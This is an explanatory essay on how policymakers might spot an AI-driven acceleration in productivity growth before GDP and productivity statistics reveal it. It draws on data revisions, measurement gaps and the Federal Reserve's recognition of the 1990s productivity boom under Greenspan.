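# How policymakers can detect transformative AI growth before official statistics show it

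## Why do official statistics show faster growth late?

Governments measure economic growth mainly through gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the final goods and services an economy produces, and productivity, which relates output to the labor and capital used to produce it. In the United States, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) estimates GDP, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) divides output by hours worked to calculate labor productivity. Both agencies publish their first figures some weeks after a quarter ends and revise them for years. If artificial intelligence (AI) sped up growth, policymakers who waited for these figures would learn of it late. Economists therefore look for earlier signs in profits, interest rates, share prices, investment and direct measures of what AI systems do.

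Two sizes of change are worth detecting. The larger would come from transformative AI, which is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. The definition sets no growth rate, but output growing 10% a year would double in about seven years, compared with 35 years at 2%. The smaller change is a lasting rise of about one percentage point in trend productivity growth, which is the growth rate after removing business-cycle swings and noise. According to BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), US output per hour grew 1.5% a year between the end of 2007 and the end of 2019. It would double in 47 years at that rate and in 28 years at 2.5%.

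The US acceleration of the late 1990s was close to the milder case. *Productivity Measurement and Monetary Policymaking During the 1990s* (Anderson and Kliesen, 2005) cites an estimate that productivity grew 0.8 percentage points a year faster in 1995–2000 than in 1973–95. A transformative acceleration would probably pass through the milder case first, so detecting the smaller change would give policymakers an earlier warning, but smaller changes are harder to detect.

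### The quantities

Labor productivity is inflation-adjusted output per hour worked. BLS found that in the second quarter of 2026, output in the nonfarm business sector (most of the private economy) rose 1.7% and hours rose 0.3%, so labor productivity rose 1.4%. US agencies state quarterly growth as an annual rate, so these figures show how much each measure would grow in a year at that quarter's pace.

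Total factor productivity is the part of output growth that more labor or more capital does not explain. Nobody observes it directly. Economists get it by subtraction, from an equation that Anderson and Kliesen set out in full and that comes to this in words:

growth of output per hour = (capital share × growth of capital per hour) + (labor share × growth of labor quality) + growth of total factor productivity

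The capital share is the fraction of income that goes to owners of capital, and the labor share is the fraction that goes to workers. Suppose output per hour grows 2%, capital per hour grows 3%, the capital share is 40% and the quality of labor does not change. Capital then accounts for 1.2 points of the growth, and the remaining 0.8 points are growth in total factor productivity. This split matters for forecasts because growth from giving each worker more equipment tapers off once the economy has adjusted to its new ratio of capital to labor. But total factor productivity growth is calculated as a remainder, so it includes any error in measuring output or capital, and capital is hard to measure.

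A workshop that pays $30 for an hour of labor and gets 10 units from it has unit labor costs (labor compensation per unit of output) of $3. If it sells each unit for $4 and has other costs of 60 cents per unit, it makes 40 cents of profit on each, a profit margin of 10%. If an hour of labor then yields 10.5 units while pay and prices stay the same, unit labor costs fall to about $2.86 and the margin rises to almost 14%. For the whole economy, growth in unit labor costs is roughly growth in hourly pay minus growth in productivity. In the second quarter of 2026, hourly pay grew 2.6% and productivity grew 1.4%, so unit labor costs grew 1.2%.

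A deflator is a price index used to convert output in dollars into real output. If sales rise 5% and the deflator rises 3%, real output has risen about 2%. Interest rates need a similar correction. A loan at 5%, when people expect 3% inflation, carries a real interest rate of 2%. The neutral rate is the real short-term interest rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy. If the neutral rate is 1%, a central bank that holds the real rate at 2% is slowing the economy. If the neutral rate has since risen to 2%, the same real rate no longer slows it. This is one reason central banks care about a change in trend growth that they cannot yet see.

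### The release calendar

The simplest source of delay is the time it takes to collect and process data. For the third quarter of 2026, which ended on September 30, BEA's *Release Schedule* put the advance GDP estimate on October 29, the second estimate on November 25 and the third on December 23. Those dates are 29, 56 and 84 days after the quarter's end. Corporate profits are first published with the second estimate.

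Productivity figures require data on both output and hours, so they come out about a week after GDP. BLS's first estimate for the third quarter of 2026, a 3.6% rise, came out on November 5, 36 days after the quarter ended (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026). BLS revises its estimate about a month later. It revised the second-quarter figure on September 3, 65 days after that quarter ended. Figures for nonfinancial corporations, a narrower sector that is better measured than the rest of business, also arrive later than the first estimate, and the first one for the second quarter came with that revision.

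Forecasts can shorten the wait a little. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta runs a model that estimates GDP growth for the current quarter from monthly data already published, using a method similar to BEA's. On September 3, 2026, the Atlanta Fed's *GDPNow* (2026) put third-quarter growth at 4.7%. BEA's first estimate, eight weeks later, was 3.4%, and its second, four weeks after that, was 4.3%. The model was closer to the second estimate than BEA's first estimate was, though one quarter is little evidence of its accuracy. Because the model is designed to predict the official number, its forecast also omits whatever BEA leaves out of GDP.

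A publication lag of one to three months is short compared with a trend that lasts a decade. An acceleration that began on July 1 would be included in a GDP figure published by the end of October, but the error in that figure may be larger than the acceleration.

### Revision

A data vintage is the set of figures for a period as they stood on a given date. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis keeps old vintages, and The FRED Blog's *Productivity growth, as seen in 1996* (2026) compares three of them for the years 1989 to 1995. In September 1996, official data put average labor productivity growth in those years at 0.89% a year. That estimate had risen to 1.40% by February 2000 and to 1.51% by June 2026.

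The first and last vintages differ by 0.62 percentage points, well over half the size of the milder acceleration described above. The agencies had made about four-fifths of the correction by early 2000. These figures cover the years before the acceleration, so the revisions corrected an error in the baseline. Anyone in 1996 who asked whether growth had picked up was comparing new figures with past growth that the agencies had badly understated.

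The new figures also failed to show the acceleration clearly until mid-1998, some three years after it started. Anderson and Kliesen traced what the agencies published, month by month, for 1995 and 1996. During most of 1995, the incoming numbers suggested faster productivity growth. By mid-1996, revisions had cut the figure for 1995 to less than 1%, which looked like a slowdown. The figures for 1996 that were published in 1996 and 1997 ranged from 0.5% to 1.5%. The data began to suggest an acceleration in the third quarter of 1997. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, had already decided by 1996 that the official numbers were too low. But the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the president, projected in its 1996 report that productivity would grow 1.2% a year through 2002, a sensible extrapolation from the data it had.

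Early figures are sometimes too high. BEA's 2001 annual revision lowered measured productivity growth over three years by more than three-quarters of a percentage point. Growth in 1973, the year economists usually give for the start of a long slowdown, was first estimated at about 3%. Later revisions cut that figure sharply, but it began to rise again in the late 1980s and by 2005 was higher than the first estimate. Anderson and Kliesen found that from 1985 to 2005, revisions raised a single quarter's productivity growth by only about a third of a point on average, but the average size of a revision, ignoring its direction, was roughly 1.8 points. A quarter first estimated at 3% could therefore have been anything from poor to excellent.

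Most of the error in early productivity estimates comes from output, because agencies can count hours more reliably. For example, BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on March 5, 2026, put productivity growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 at 2.8%, based on a 2.6% rise in output and a 0.2% fall in hours. A later BLS estimate, reported in Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*, was 1.8%. The estimate for hours was unchanged, but output growth was revised down to 1.5%.

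Estimates of GDP growth have changed just as much. BEA first put growth in the first quarter of 2026 at 2.0%, then revised it to 1.6%, 2.1% and, in September, 2.5%. Its estimate for the third quarter rose from 3.4% in *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) to 4.3% four weeks later in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). According to Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, part of the increase was business investment in software and the AI buildout that the first estimate had missed. The 3.6% productivity figure of November 5 came before that revision.

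The agencies also correct their data for some parts of the economy sooner than for others. Anderson and Kliesen cite the economist Zvi Griliches, who pointed out in 1994 that well-measured sectors such as manufacturing get large revisions soon, because good data on them keep arriving. For services, the agencies extrapolate at first and make corrections years later. Early data for the 1990s showed no acceleration in services, but data available by 2005 suggested that the trend had more than doubled around 1995. Many of the first uses of generative AI are in office work, law, software and customer service, so official statistics may again be slow to show its effects.

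Revisions matter less when the change in growth is larger. An error of 1.8 points in a quarter can easily hide a one-point rise in the trend, and telling that rise from ordinary noise takes longer still. But an error of that size could not hide growth of 10% a year for long. If AI caused growth that fast, the main delay would be the wait for the statistics to be released, unless they didn't measure the new output.

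### Prices that miss quality

Official statistics can understate growth when the deflator misses improvements in quality. Suppose a service costs 3% more than last year but is also 2% better. A statistician who adjusts for quality records a price rise of 1%, while one who cannot records 3%. If spending on the service rose 5%, the first finds that real output grew about 4% and the second finds 2%. Both use the same hours worked, so the second statistician's estimate of productivity growth is also two percentage points lower.

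In the period that Anderson and Kliesen studied, BEA used components of the consumer price index to deflate about 57% of business output, so any bias in those components carried over to measured output. Statisticians had detailed methods for adjusting the prices of computers and semiconductors for quality, but few for services. As a result, the makers of technology looked extremely productive while many of its users looked stagnant.

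Official statistics can also err in the opposite direction, by showing a technological acceleration that did not happen. Semiconductor prices appeared to fall much faster from early 1997, and some economists inferred total factor productivity directly from that fall. A BLS economist later explained that the apparent break most likely occurred because the agency changed its data source and began to use prices from catalogs and industry publications.

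A deflator that misses the same amount of quality improvement every year lowers measured growth equally in every year, so it doesn't hide a change in growth. It does hide one when the bias grows, as it would if quality began to improve faster in services whose quality statisticians don't adjust for.

Statisticians largely measure the output of government and nonprofit organizations by their inputs, chiefly labor, so measured productivity growth is zero by construction. If a tax office used AI to handle twice as many cases with the same staff, the extra cases would add nothing to GDP. Analysts usually leave these sectors out of productivity analyses for this reason.

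### Investment counted as cost

National accountants must also separate what a firm uses up this year from what it builds for later. They subtract purchases that count as intermediate inputs, because the price of the final product already includes their value, but treat investment as final output that adds to GDP.

Until its 1999 comprehensive revision of the national accounts, BEA treated the software that businesses bought as an intermediate input. The revision reclassified it as fixed investment. In an economy that sells $100 of consumer goods and whose firms buy $10 of software to make them, GDP is $100 under the old rule and $110 under the new one. If consumer goods rise to $102 and software to $13 the next year, with prices unchanged, GDP grows 2% under the old rule and about 4.5% under the new one, from $110 to $115. The reclassification always raises the level of GDP, but it raises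 growth only when software spending grows faster than everything else, as it did in the 1990s.

The FRED Blog notes that the 1999 revision, together with other statistical changes, raised measured productivity growth for the whole decade. The effect was largest outside manufacturing. Anderson and Kliesen cite a pre-revision estimate that the service sector contributed nothing to total factor productivity growth. After the revision, the same researchers put the contribution of all industries outside manufacturing at 0.5 percentage points a year for 1990–95 and 0.6 points for 1995–99. Before the revision, policymakers had spent three years debating the information technology boom using accounts that counted one of its main products as an expense.

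Software at least has a price. Much of what firms spend to make a new technology useful never appears as a purchase: staff retrain, managers learn, whole departments change how they work. Economists call this intangible investment, and most of it still counts as cost. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson worked out what follows for the statistics and named it the productivity J-curve, after the shape of the error over time. Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn't Technology Sped Up Productivity?* summarizes their work. The mechanism is easiest to follow in a single firm:

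1. A firm has 100 workers who make 100 units a year. It buys an AI system and moves five of the workers to redesigning its processes around it.
2. Output falls to 95 while hours stay the same, so measured productivity falls 5%. The five have made something valuable, a better way of working, but the accounts record only their wages.
3. The next year the new process is ready. The five return to their old jobs and everyone produces 10% more. Output is 110, and measured productivity jumps by almost 16% from its depressed level.
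4. With the redesign counted as output, the firm would have produced roughly 100, 100 and 110. The statistics first understated growth and then overstated it.

In step 3, total factor productivity is distorted in a second way. The new process is a kind of capital, but nobody recorded it, so its contribution is counted in the residual. In an economy with many such firms, the dip lasts as long as investment in unmeasured capital outpaces investment in measured capital.

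Historically, productivity growth has picked up long after major technologies arrived, which fits this idea. Steam took nearly 50 years to show up in US productivity figures. Productivity grew slowly for the first 25 years after the electric motor and the internal combustion engine arrived, then twice as fast for a decade from 1915. Computers were followed by about 25 years of slow growth, then a surge from 1995 to 2005.

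The J-curve is hard to use as a guide to the present because it predicts weak productivity at first, which is also what a disappointing technology would produce. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson try to distinguish the two by inferring intangible investment from stock-market valuations, so the answer depends on investors being right. Their early estimate of unmeasured AI investment was also small, at 0.55% of output in 2017. Only the yearly change in that share reduces measured growth, so even if it had risen from zero since 2010, it would have taken less than a tenth of a percentage point off annual growth. To hide a one-point acceleration, unmeasured investment would have to rise by 1% of GDP every year, which in an economy of roughly $30 trillion means about $300 billion more each year than the year before. That could perhaps happen for a few years during a very fast buildout, but it is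 hard to see how it could continue for a decade.

### What AI adds

In *Making AI Count*, Diane Coyle and John Lourenze Poquiz (2025) examine where the national accounts would miss AI. They conclude that conventional statistics reveal a transformation "only with long lags", because statisticians first have to update their classifications, surveys and even concepts.

Some gaps arise because AI services cross borders. A British firm may pay an American company for answers computed in a third country. The investment, electricity use and output then appear in different national accounts, and trade statistics are too coarse to connect them. Statistical agencies also do not collect data on which AI services firms buy. These purchases are recorded in a general software category, or the AI comes bundled with a search engine or an office program. Consumers often pay nothing for AI services, and household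 consumption in the national accounts does not directly reflect this free use. In May 2025, about 15.5 million of OpenAI's estimated 400 million weekly users subscribed to its standard paid service.

AI also makes the deflator problem worse. AI services improve through updates and user feedback while their prices stay the same, and statisticians can't easily apply the methods they developed for cars, whose features are visible and fairly stable. In health care, a more accurate diagnosis may leave spending unchanged or reduce it. Where statisticians measure output by spending, they would then record no change in output or a decline.

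Changed business processes are, to my mind's eye of the accounts, the least visible gap of all.

Coyle and Poquiz compare the changes AI brings to how businesses operate with the arrival of steam. National accounts from that era, had they existed, would have shown more steam engines going into industry and more cotton coming out, but not the rise of the factory system. Measuring that would have required counting factories and urban textile workers. Today's equivalents include Walmart's use of AI to forecast demand and Qantas's use of it to plan routes that burn less fuel. Gains like these appear in the statistics late, as a rise in total factor productivity whose cause isn't identified.

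Some gains may even lower GDP at first. If a chatbot sorts patients accurately or a legal task takes one hour instead of ten, people pay for fewer services, and recorded output can fall even though they are better off. Coyle and Poquiz accept that total output may eventually rise, presumably as people spend the savings on other things, so this effect is also partly a delay. They do not estimate how much growth any of these gaps would hide, and they base their case more on how the accounts work than on measured shortfalls.

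The System of National Accounts, the international standard for compiling GDP, has begun to change. Its 2025 edition makes AI a distinct type of software and recommends that agencies record data as an asset. Software already counts as investment, so listing AI separately makes the spending easier to see without adding to GDP. Recording data as an asset does add to GDP, but statisticians value the data by what it cost to produce, and Coyle and Poquiz point out that the worth of training data depends on how good the models become. Valuing assets by cost also fails for what AI itself produces. A film or program that a model makes for almost nothing would enter the accounts as an investment of almost nothing, even if a firm earned money from it for years.

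### The condition of the US agencies

All of this assumes that the agencies are operating normally. In late 2025, a 43-day federal government shutdown stopped data collection and publication. BEA (2025) canceled the advance estimate of third-quarter GDP and published two estimates instead of the usual three, the first on December 23, 84 days after the quarter ended. BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) for that quarter came out on January 8, 100 days after the quarter ended, compared with 36 days for the same quarter a year later. It reported productivity growth of 4.9%, the fastest in two years. According to The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years*, it also raised the second-quarter figure from 3.3% to 4.1%.

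The disruption continued after the shutdown ended. BEA moved its first estimate for the fourth quarter from January 29 to February 20 and postponed its second estimate because it would not have enough source data in time (BEA 2026). Releases were back on their normal schedule by the autumn of 2026.

Political pressure on the agencies has continued. In August 2025 President Trump fired the head of BLS after a weak jobs report that also cut the previous two months' job gains by 258,000. On November 26, 2026, the day after BEA raised third-quarter growth to 4.3%, he called the earlier, lower figure fake and demanded an investigation (Boak 2026, *Trump calls the pre-election GDP figures 'fake'*). He offered no evidence of political motives, and BEA sets its revision dates in advance without regard to elections. Brown (2026) wrote in *Trump demands investigation into GDP data revisions* that the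 accusation could renew concerns about interference in economic data. Such pressure could make an acceleration harder to detect, because the official figures eventually caught up with the growth of the 1990s through large upward revisions, and an agency whose staff feared for their jobs after every large revision would have a reason to make smaller ones.

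## How did the Federal Reserve recognize the productivity acceleration of the 1990s?

In the 1990s the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, worked with the same late and faulty figures as everyone else, but its chairman, Alan Greenspan, suspected faster productivity growth years before those figures showed it. His reasoning is easy to follow because the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates, eventually publishes verbatim transcripts of its meetings. *How Does the FOMC Learn About Economic Revolutions?* (Anderson and Kliesen, 2011) traces the discussion of productivity in the transcripts from 1992 to 2001. Nineteen people debate at these meetings, seven governors in Washington and the presidents of the twelve regional Reserve Banks, but only twelve vote at any one time. Staff economists in Washington supply a forecast so influential that Laurence Meyer, who became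 a governor in 1996, called it the committee's thirteenth member (Meyer, in *Inside the FOMC*).

Productivity matters to an interest rate decision because it affects how fast the economy can grow without raising inflation. That rate is roughly the growth of labor input plus the growth of productivity. In August 1992, Fed staff estimated each at 1%, for a total of 2%. Committee members also thought of prices as a markup over unit labor costs. If hourly pay rises 3.5% and productivity rises 1%, unit labor costs rise about 2.5%, and so do prices if firms keep the same markup. If productivity actually rises 2.5%, unit labor costs rise only about 1%. A committee that still assumes 1% productivity growth will overestimate inflation and may raise rates unnecessarily.

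### Two hypotheses

Greenspan asked about the productivity trend in August 1992, when the economy was recovering from the 1990–91 recession and output per hour was rising quickly. David Stockton, a senior staff economist, told him that productivity normally jumps early in a recovery because firms get more out of the workers they already have. He said the growth so far was about what one would expect with a trend of 1%. He also pointed out that many people had seen a similar jump after the recession of the early 1980s and concluded that the trend had risen to 2% or more. But productivity grew more slowly than they expected for the rest of that decade.

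On December 22, 1992, Greenspan gave two explanations for the rapid productivity growth and said both might be right. The recession might have left firms using their workers and machines inefficiently, in which case productivity could rise quickly only until firms had eliminated that inefficiency. The other explanation was that the long-term trend in productivity growth might have risen.

Greenspan based his case for a higher productivity trend mostly on software. Firms had bought computers for years with little benefit, which he attributed to a lack of useful programs. Such programs had multiplied over the previous five or six years, and he cited Microsoft's share price as the market's valuation of them. At a breakfast he had attended with the president of the New York Fed, manufacturers thought their restructuring had only begun. An old friend whose company used to supply electric motors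 to steel mills told him that people there now thought in terms of complete computer systems for manufacturing. Greenspan added that output per hour had started to rise faster outside manufacturing as well.

This evidence was thin. Microsoft's share price showed that investors expected the company to make money, which it could do even if its customers became no more productive. Greenspan also suggested that the cost of medical insurance and training might have made managers reluctant to hire, which would temporarily raise output per hour. He described how to distinguish his two explanations. Further growth in output would require a marked rise in employment if firms were already close to full efficiency, but a smaller rise if the productivity trend had increased.

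By that test, the next three years mostly supported the cyclical explanation. Unemployment fell steadily from a peak above 7.5% in 1992 to about 5.5% in 1995. Measured productivity also weakened. In August 1993, Fed governor Wayne Angell complained that business-sector productivity had fallen by 1.5% and 2.5% in successive quarters, while manufacturing productivity was rising at 4.5% to 5%. Revisions to the national accounts then made the figures more puzzling.

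Greenspan doubted the figures. Unemployment and new claims for unemployment benefits were falling, and the average working week was getting longer. "It just doesn't make sense," he told the September meeting, that productivity should be falling too. He guessed that the economy was growing at more than 2%, perhaps 2.5%, and conceded that he might seem to be choosing a number to suit the policy he wanted. But productivity could have been falling. If output grows 1% and hours grow 2.5%, productivity falls by about 1.5%. It would be odd for firms to add labor faster than sales grow, but they sometimes do so when they expect sales to improve.

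Despite his suspicion, Greenspan led the FOMC in doubling its policy rate from 3% to 6% between February 1994 and early 1995 to head off inflation. Kliesen studied that episode and found that the staff's forecasts modestly but systematically overpredicted inflation, and that Greenspan eventually saw stronger productivity growth as a key reason. These errors were better evidence than a breakfast conversation because repeated misses in the same direction probably mean that something is wrong with the forecasting model, although they don't identify what.

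At the December 19, 1995 meeting, Greenspan returned to the subject with a longer historical argument. He drew on Paul David, a Stanford economist who had studied how slowly factories gained from electric power. Owners had to reorganize production around the new motors before productivity rose much. Greenspan thought firms were now at the same stage with computers, wasting much of their spending and yet to restructure large parts of their business. He said the official figures showed no gain because "the data are lousy". For example, they left out investment in staff training. He called all this a hypothesis and thought it would take five to ten years to be sure of it.

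This explanation was plausible, and later work on the productivity J-curve supports it. But like the J-curve, it did not predict when the boom would come, and weak productivity figures could not count as evidence against it. Greenspan needed evidence that did not depend on measured productivity, and in 1996 he found some in prices.

### The decision of September 1996

By early 1996 the FOMC had lowered its policy rate to 5.25%, and by the middle of the year unemployment was falling again. The staff estimated that inflation would start to rise once unemployment fell below a level between 5.5% and 6%. At the July meeting, Meyer's first, they reported that the economy had grown at about 3% in the first half of the year, compared with a sustainable rate of 2%. Greenspan disagreed with their inflation and productivity forecasts, but he did not convince Meyer, who held a more traditional view of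 the economy. *How the Fed helped the US* (Tran, 1996) reported that unemployment was 5.1% in August, the lowest in seven years.

In September 1996, Greenspan was under pressure to raise interest rates. On September 17, Reuters disclosed that eight of the twelve Reserve Banks had asked for an increase in the discount rate, at which the Fed lends to banks. The Fed called in the FBI to find the source of the leak, according to Business Standard's *Fed Calls In Fbi To Probe Interest Rate Leaks* (1996). Meyer later recalled, in a passage quoted by the think tank CEPR, that he and fellow governor Janet Yellen visited Greenspan before the September meeting and warned him that they could not support him much longer if he kept putting off a rate rise. Most Wall Street analysts expected a rise, according to CEPR (2016).

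The committee met on September 24 and kept the rate at 5.25%. According to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (1996), members saw wages rising faster than a year earlier, while consumer price inflation excluding food and energy had edged lower. There were widespread reports of large productivity gains at individual businesses, but measured productivity for the whole economy had grown only weakly, so members looked at its components. Productivity had risen fairly sharply in manufacturing. In noncorporate businesses, which were largely services, it had been falling for many years, which members found "implausible". They concluded that official statistics probably understated the output of services, and therefore productivity growth. Greenspan later described a staff study of this problem by Carol Corrado and Lawrence Slifman as his main research evidence against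 raising the rate immediately.

Members also noted that high profit margins could absorb higher costs for a time. Others pointed to workers' fear of losing their jobs and to slow growth in benefit costs, which held down total pay.

Only one member, Gary Stern of the Minneapolis Fed, voted to raise rates. The 11–1 vote understates the disagreement, because seven Reserve Bank presidents had no vote that year and a few of those who voted with Greenspan could have accepted a small increase. The St. Louis Fed's *Guiding Monetary Policy during a Productivity Boom* (2026), by Kevin Kliesen and David Wheelock, cites later Fed chairman Ben Bernanke's judgment that a "substantial minority" favored tighter policy in the second half of 1996. The committee also kept a formal bias toward raising rates, so that it would respond promptly to signs of higher inflation.

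Kliesen and Wheelock compare productivity growth as the agencies first reported it with the revised figures:

| Growth in output per hour over four quarters, to | First reported | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 1995 | 3.4% | 1.6% |
| Third quarter of 1996 | 0.4% | 2.5% |

The first reports showed a fall of three percentage points, but the revised figures show a rise of 0.9 points. Greenspan could not have seen the 0.4% figure in September, because the quarter had not ended. When it came out, the official evidence against his view looked even stronger than it had on the day of the decision.

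Price data, however, increasingly supported his view. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Federal Open Market Committee Meeting* (1996) for November 13, Robert Parry, president of the San Francisco Fed, reported that conventional equations had overpredicted third-quarter inflation by a wide margin. Michael Prell, the staff's research director, suspected that official GDP was too low. Firms had used plenty of labor, and measured national income, which should equal the value of output, had grown more than measured spending. The Bureau of Economic Analysis had also been unable to do its regular annual revision that year.

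Participants at the same meeting offered other explanations for low inflation. Michael Moskow, president of the Chicago Fed, reported that competition made it extremely hard for firms to raise prices and that steel prices were down, partly because of imports. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had also changed how it calculated consumer prices, and Stockton estimated that this had lowered reported inflation in 1996 by about 0.2 percentage points.

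Measured productivity in those service businesses had been falling for about two decades, so the error in the data was old and could not show that growth had recently risen. The evidence of a change came from the combination of faster wage growth, steady or falling inflation and healthy profits. Greenspan was still certain that the official productivity data were inaccurate. In February 1997 he told a colleague who doubted the pickup that the one thing the committee knew about the data "is that they are wrong".

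### When everyone else accepted it

Economists now usually date the acceleration to about 1995. Anderson and Kliesen's account lets readers compare when different groups accepted it, though acceptance came in steps and the dates are partly a matter of judgment.

| Who | Estimate of trend productivity growth, or position | When they accepted a clear rise |
|---|---|---|
| Greenspan | Possible rise (December 1992); rise hidden by bad data (December 1995) | 1996 at the latest |
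| Federal Reserve Board staff | 1% (August 1992); 1.5% (May 1998); 1.9% (March 1999); 2.25% (June 1999); 3% (February 2000) | 1998–99 |
| Private forecasters | About 1.5% until 2000, then about 2.5% | 2000 |
| Council of Economic Advisers | 1.2% (1996); 1.6% (mid-1999); 2.3% (2001) | Between 1999 and 2001 |

The staff began to recognize the acceleration publicly in February 1998, when the Fed's report to Congress suggested that high investment in information technology "may finally be translating" into a faster productivity trend. The next report, in July, put average productivity growth over the previous three years at about 1.5%, well below what later data showed. The private forecasters in the table, who were surveyed by the Philadelphia Fed, changed their forecasts by a full percentage point in a single year after hardly changing them for most of a decade.

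Not all of Greenspan's colleagues revised their estimates when the staff did. In May 1999 Meyer still thought 2.25% was too high an estimate of trend productivity growth. By February 2000 he was defending an estimate of 3%, which the president of the Boston Fed pointed out was higher than almost anyone else's.

Outsiders couldn't see most of this. In June 1999 the committee considered raising its target ranges for money growth, which faster productivity growth might have justified. Greenspan argued against it because the Fed would have had to explain that its estimate of trend productivity growth had risen from 1% to 2.25%, and defend the number. The committee left the ranges unchanged. The Fed's unwillingness to discuss the estimate added another delay for anyone trying to learn about the acceleration from the central bank.

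Once the staff accepted the acceleration, they seem to have overestimated it. In August 2000 they projected trend growth of 3.5% for that year and 3.75% for 2001, more than two percentage points above their figure for the early 1990s. The acceleration was 0.8 points by the later estimate. Part of the difference arose because the staff's early-1990s figure was too low, but that probably does not explain all of it.

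While the economy kept growing, it was hard to tell which of the two hypotheses of 1992 was right. Greenspan admitted in May 1999 that he saw no way to distinguish a cyclical gain from a lasting one until afterward. The 2001 recession helped settle the question. Productivity growth usually falls in a recession because firms keep more workers than they need, and a cyclical gain should have faded in the downturn. Instead, productivity growth rose. This evidence came about six years after the trend changed.

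### From falling costs to rising demand

In 1996 Greenspan cited faster productivity growth as a reason not to raise interest rates, but by 2000 he was citing it as a reason to raise them. The explanation is how quickly people spend income they expect to earn later.

He described the mechanism in June 1998. When productivity accelerates, investors expect higher profits, share prices rise and households who own shares spend more. Suppose shares are worth $150 for every $100 of annual output. News that productivity will grow one percentage point faster for many years raises share prices by a fifth, or $30. Households spend an extra five cents a year for each dollar of new wealth, so demand rises by $1.50 in the first year, but the economy can produce only about $1 more. Businesses widen the gap by buying new equipment before it has raised output.

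Donald Kohn, then the staff's director of monetary affairs, presented a simulation in which productivity growth rose by one percentage point in 1999 and stayed at the higher rate for a decade. Inflation improved at first but later began to rise if unemployment stayed at its new, lower level, because demand increased at once while supply caught up gradually. Real interest rates had to rise to prevent this. J. Alfred Broaddus, president of the Richmond Fed, used the same reasoning in May 1999 to argue for an immediate rate increase. He said that people who expected higher incomes would borrow to spend them early, and that private domestic purchases were already growing at an annual rate of 7.5%. He believed faster productivity growth had raised the neutral rate, so the Fed had to raise its policy rate too.

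In August 1999 Greenspan recommended a quarter-point increase in interest rates, while insisting that he could see no inflation in the price data. In October he challenged the staff's productivity forecasts. Each time productivity growth rose, the staff assumed it would level off, but he thought it had been rising by about half a percentage point a year since early 1997. If it kept rising, the inflation they expected would arrive much later. He accepted that it would arrive eventually, because employers were running out of people to hire and pay would at some point grow faster than even accelerating productivity.

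By May 2000 Greenspan was recommending a half-point increase, which took the policy rate to 6.5%. The latest published data implied that productivity had grown at an annual rate of only 1.5% in the first quarter, after an adjustment for defense spending. Greenspan did not believe this "for a fraction of a second", since profit margins were still widening, and a staff calculation from corporate income data gave a growth rate of 6%. Much as in 1996, he relied on profits rather than the official productivity figure, but this time he concluded that rates should rise.

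Austan Goolsbee, now president of the Chicago Fed, has suggested that a surprise surge in productivity leaves room for lower rates, as in 1995, while one that everybody expects raises the risk of inflation, as in 1999 (Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026)).

Anderson and Kliesen criticize the later rate increases as a fight against inflation that was not yet in evidence, but the record is less clear. Inflation was between 1% and 2% from 1997 to early 1999 and between 3% and 4% from early 2000 to mid-2001, though energy prices contributed to the rise and the staff expected inflation excluding food and energy to stay near 2%. Growth then slowed abruptly. Governor Edward Gramlich had warned in June 2000 that the committee might already have done enough, and in January 2001 it held an emergency conference call about weak employment, earnings and sales. By January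 2002 it had cut the policy rate to 1.75%. Greenspan and the staff believed in the higher productivity trend throughout, and later data proved them right, but knowing the trend had not enabled them to predict demand.

### Skill or luck?

People who argued with Greenspan at the time have mostly come to credit him. Alan Blinder, his vice chair from 1994 to 1996, told Fortune (2026) that Greenspan had seen something real before it was visible in the data, but compared him with Joe DiMaggio, whose 56-game hitting streak also needed some luck. In *Remembering Greenspan*, written after his death, Yellen (2026) said that she and other colleagues had found his argument hard to follow at first, and that she came to think he was right. The Atlantic Council's *The Greenspan legacy* credits his ability to piece together equipment orders, technology spending and the results of individual firms. These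 accounts were all given after his judgment had turned out well, and the 1992 transcript complicates them.

If the productivity trend changed around 1995, Greenspan began to suspect it about three years too soon, and announcing a new era in December 1992 would have been a false alarm. Anyone who keeps expecting a boom will also eventually be right. In his defense, he presented the idea as one of two hypotheses and still raised rates sharply in 1994.

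He may also have seen the cause before it was large enough to affect the whole economy. Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt studied several hundred large firms between 1987 and 1991 and estimated that computers returned nearly 50% a year after depreciation. A return that high may well include the payoff to training and reorganization. Another study, of 517 large firms, found that information technology made up about 2% of their tangible assets in 1987 and 8% in 1996. Even an excellent return on 2% of a firm's assets adds little to total output, and the same return on 8% adds four times as much. Anderson and Kliesen cite both studies and note that such research rarely came up at FOMC meetings.

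Low inflation had other causes too. A column in Advisor Perspectives (2026) stresses Greenspan's economic and demographic good fortune and the low inflation he inherited from Paul Volcker. A growing supply of willing workers lets firms expand without bidding up wages. In October 1999 Meyer listed nine forces that he expected to push inflation up, and several were reversals of earlier good luck, such as cheap imports and slow growth in benefit costs. In 1996 Greenspan argued that workers were not demanding higher pay because they feared losing their jobs. By early 1999 he accepted that this fear had, if anything, eased, yet pay was still not accelerating, and he gave more weight to global competition.

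The best argument against cheap imports as the explanation for low inflation is that they should squeeze the profits of the domestic firms that compete with them, and margins were high. The revised data also confirm that productivity accelerated. If pay growth had stayed the same, an acceleration of 0.8 percentage points would have reduced the growth of unit labor costs by 0.8 points a year, a large amount when consumer prices were rising about 3%. Imports and labor supply may still have helped hold down inflation, but we cannot tell from the transcripts how much.

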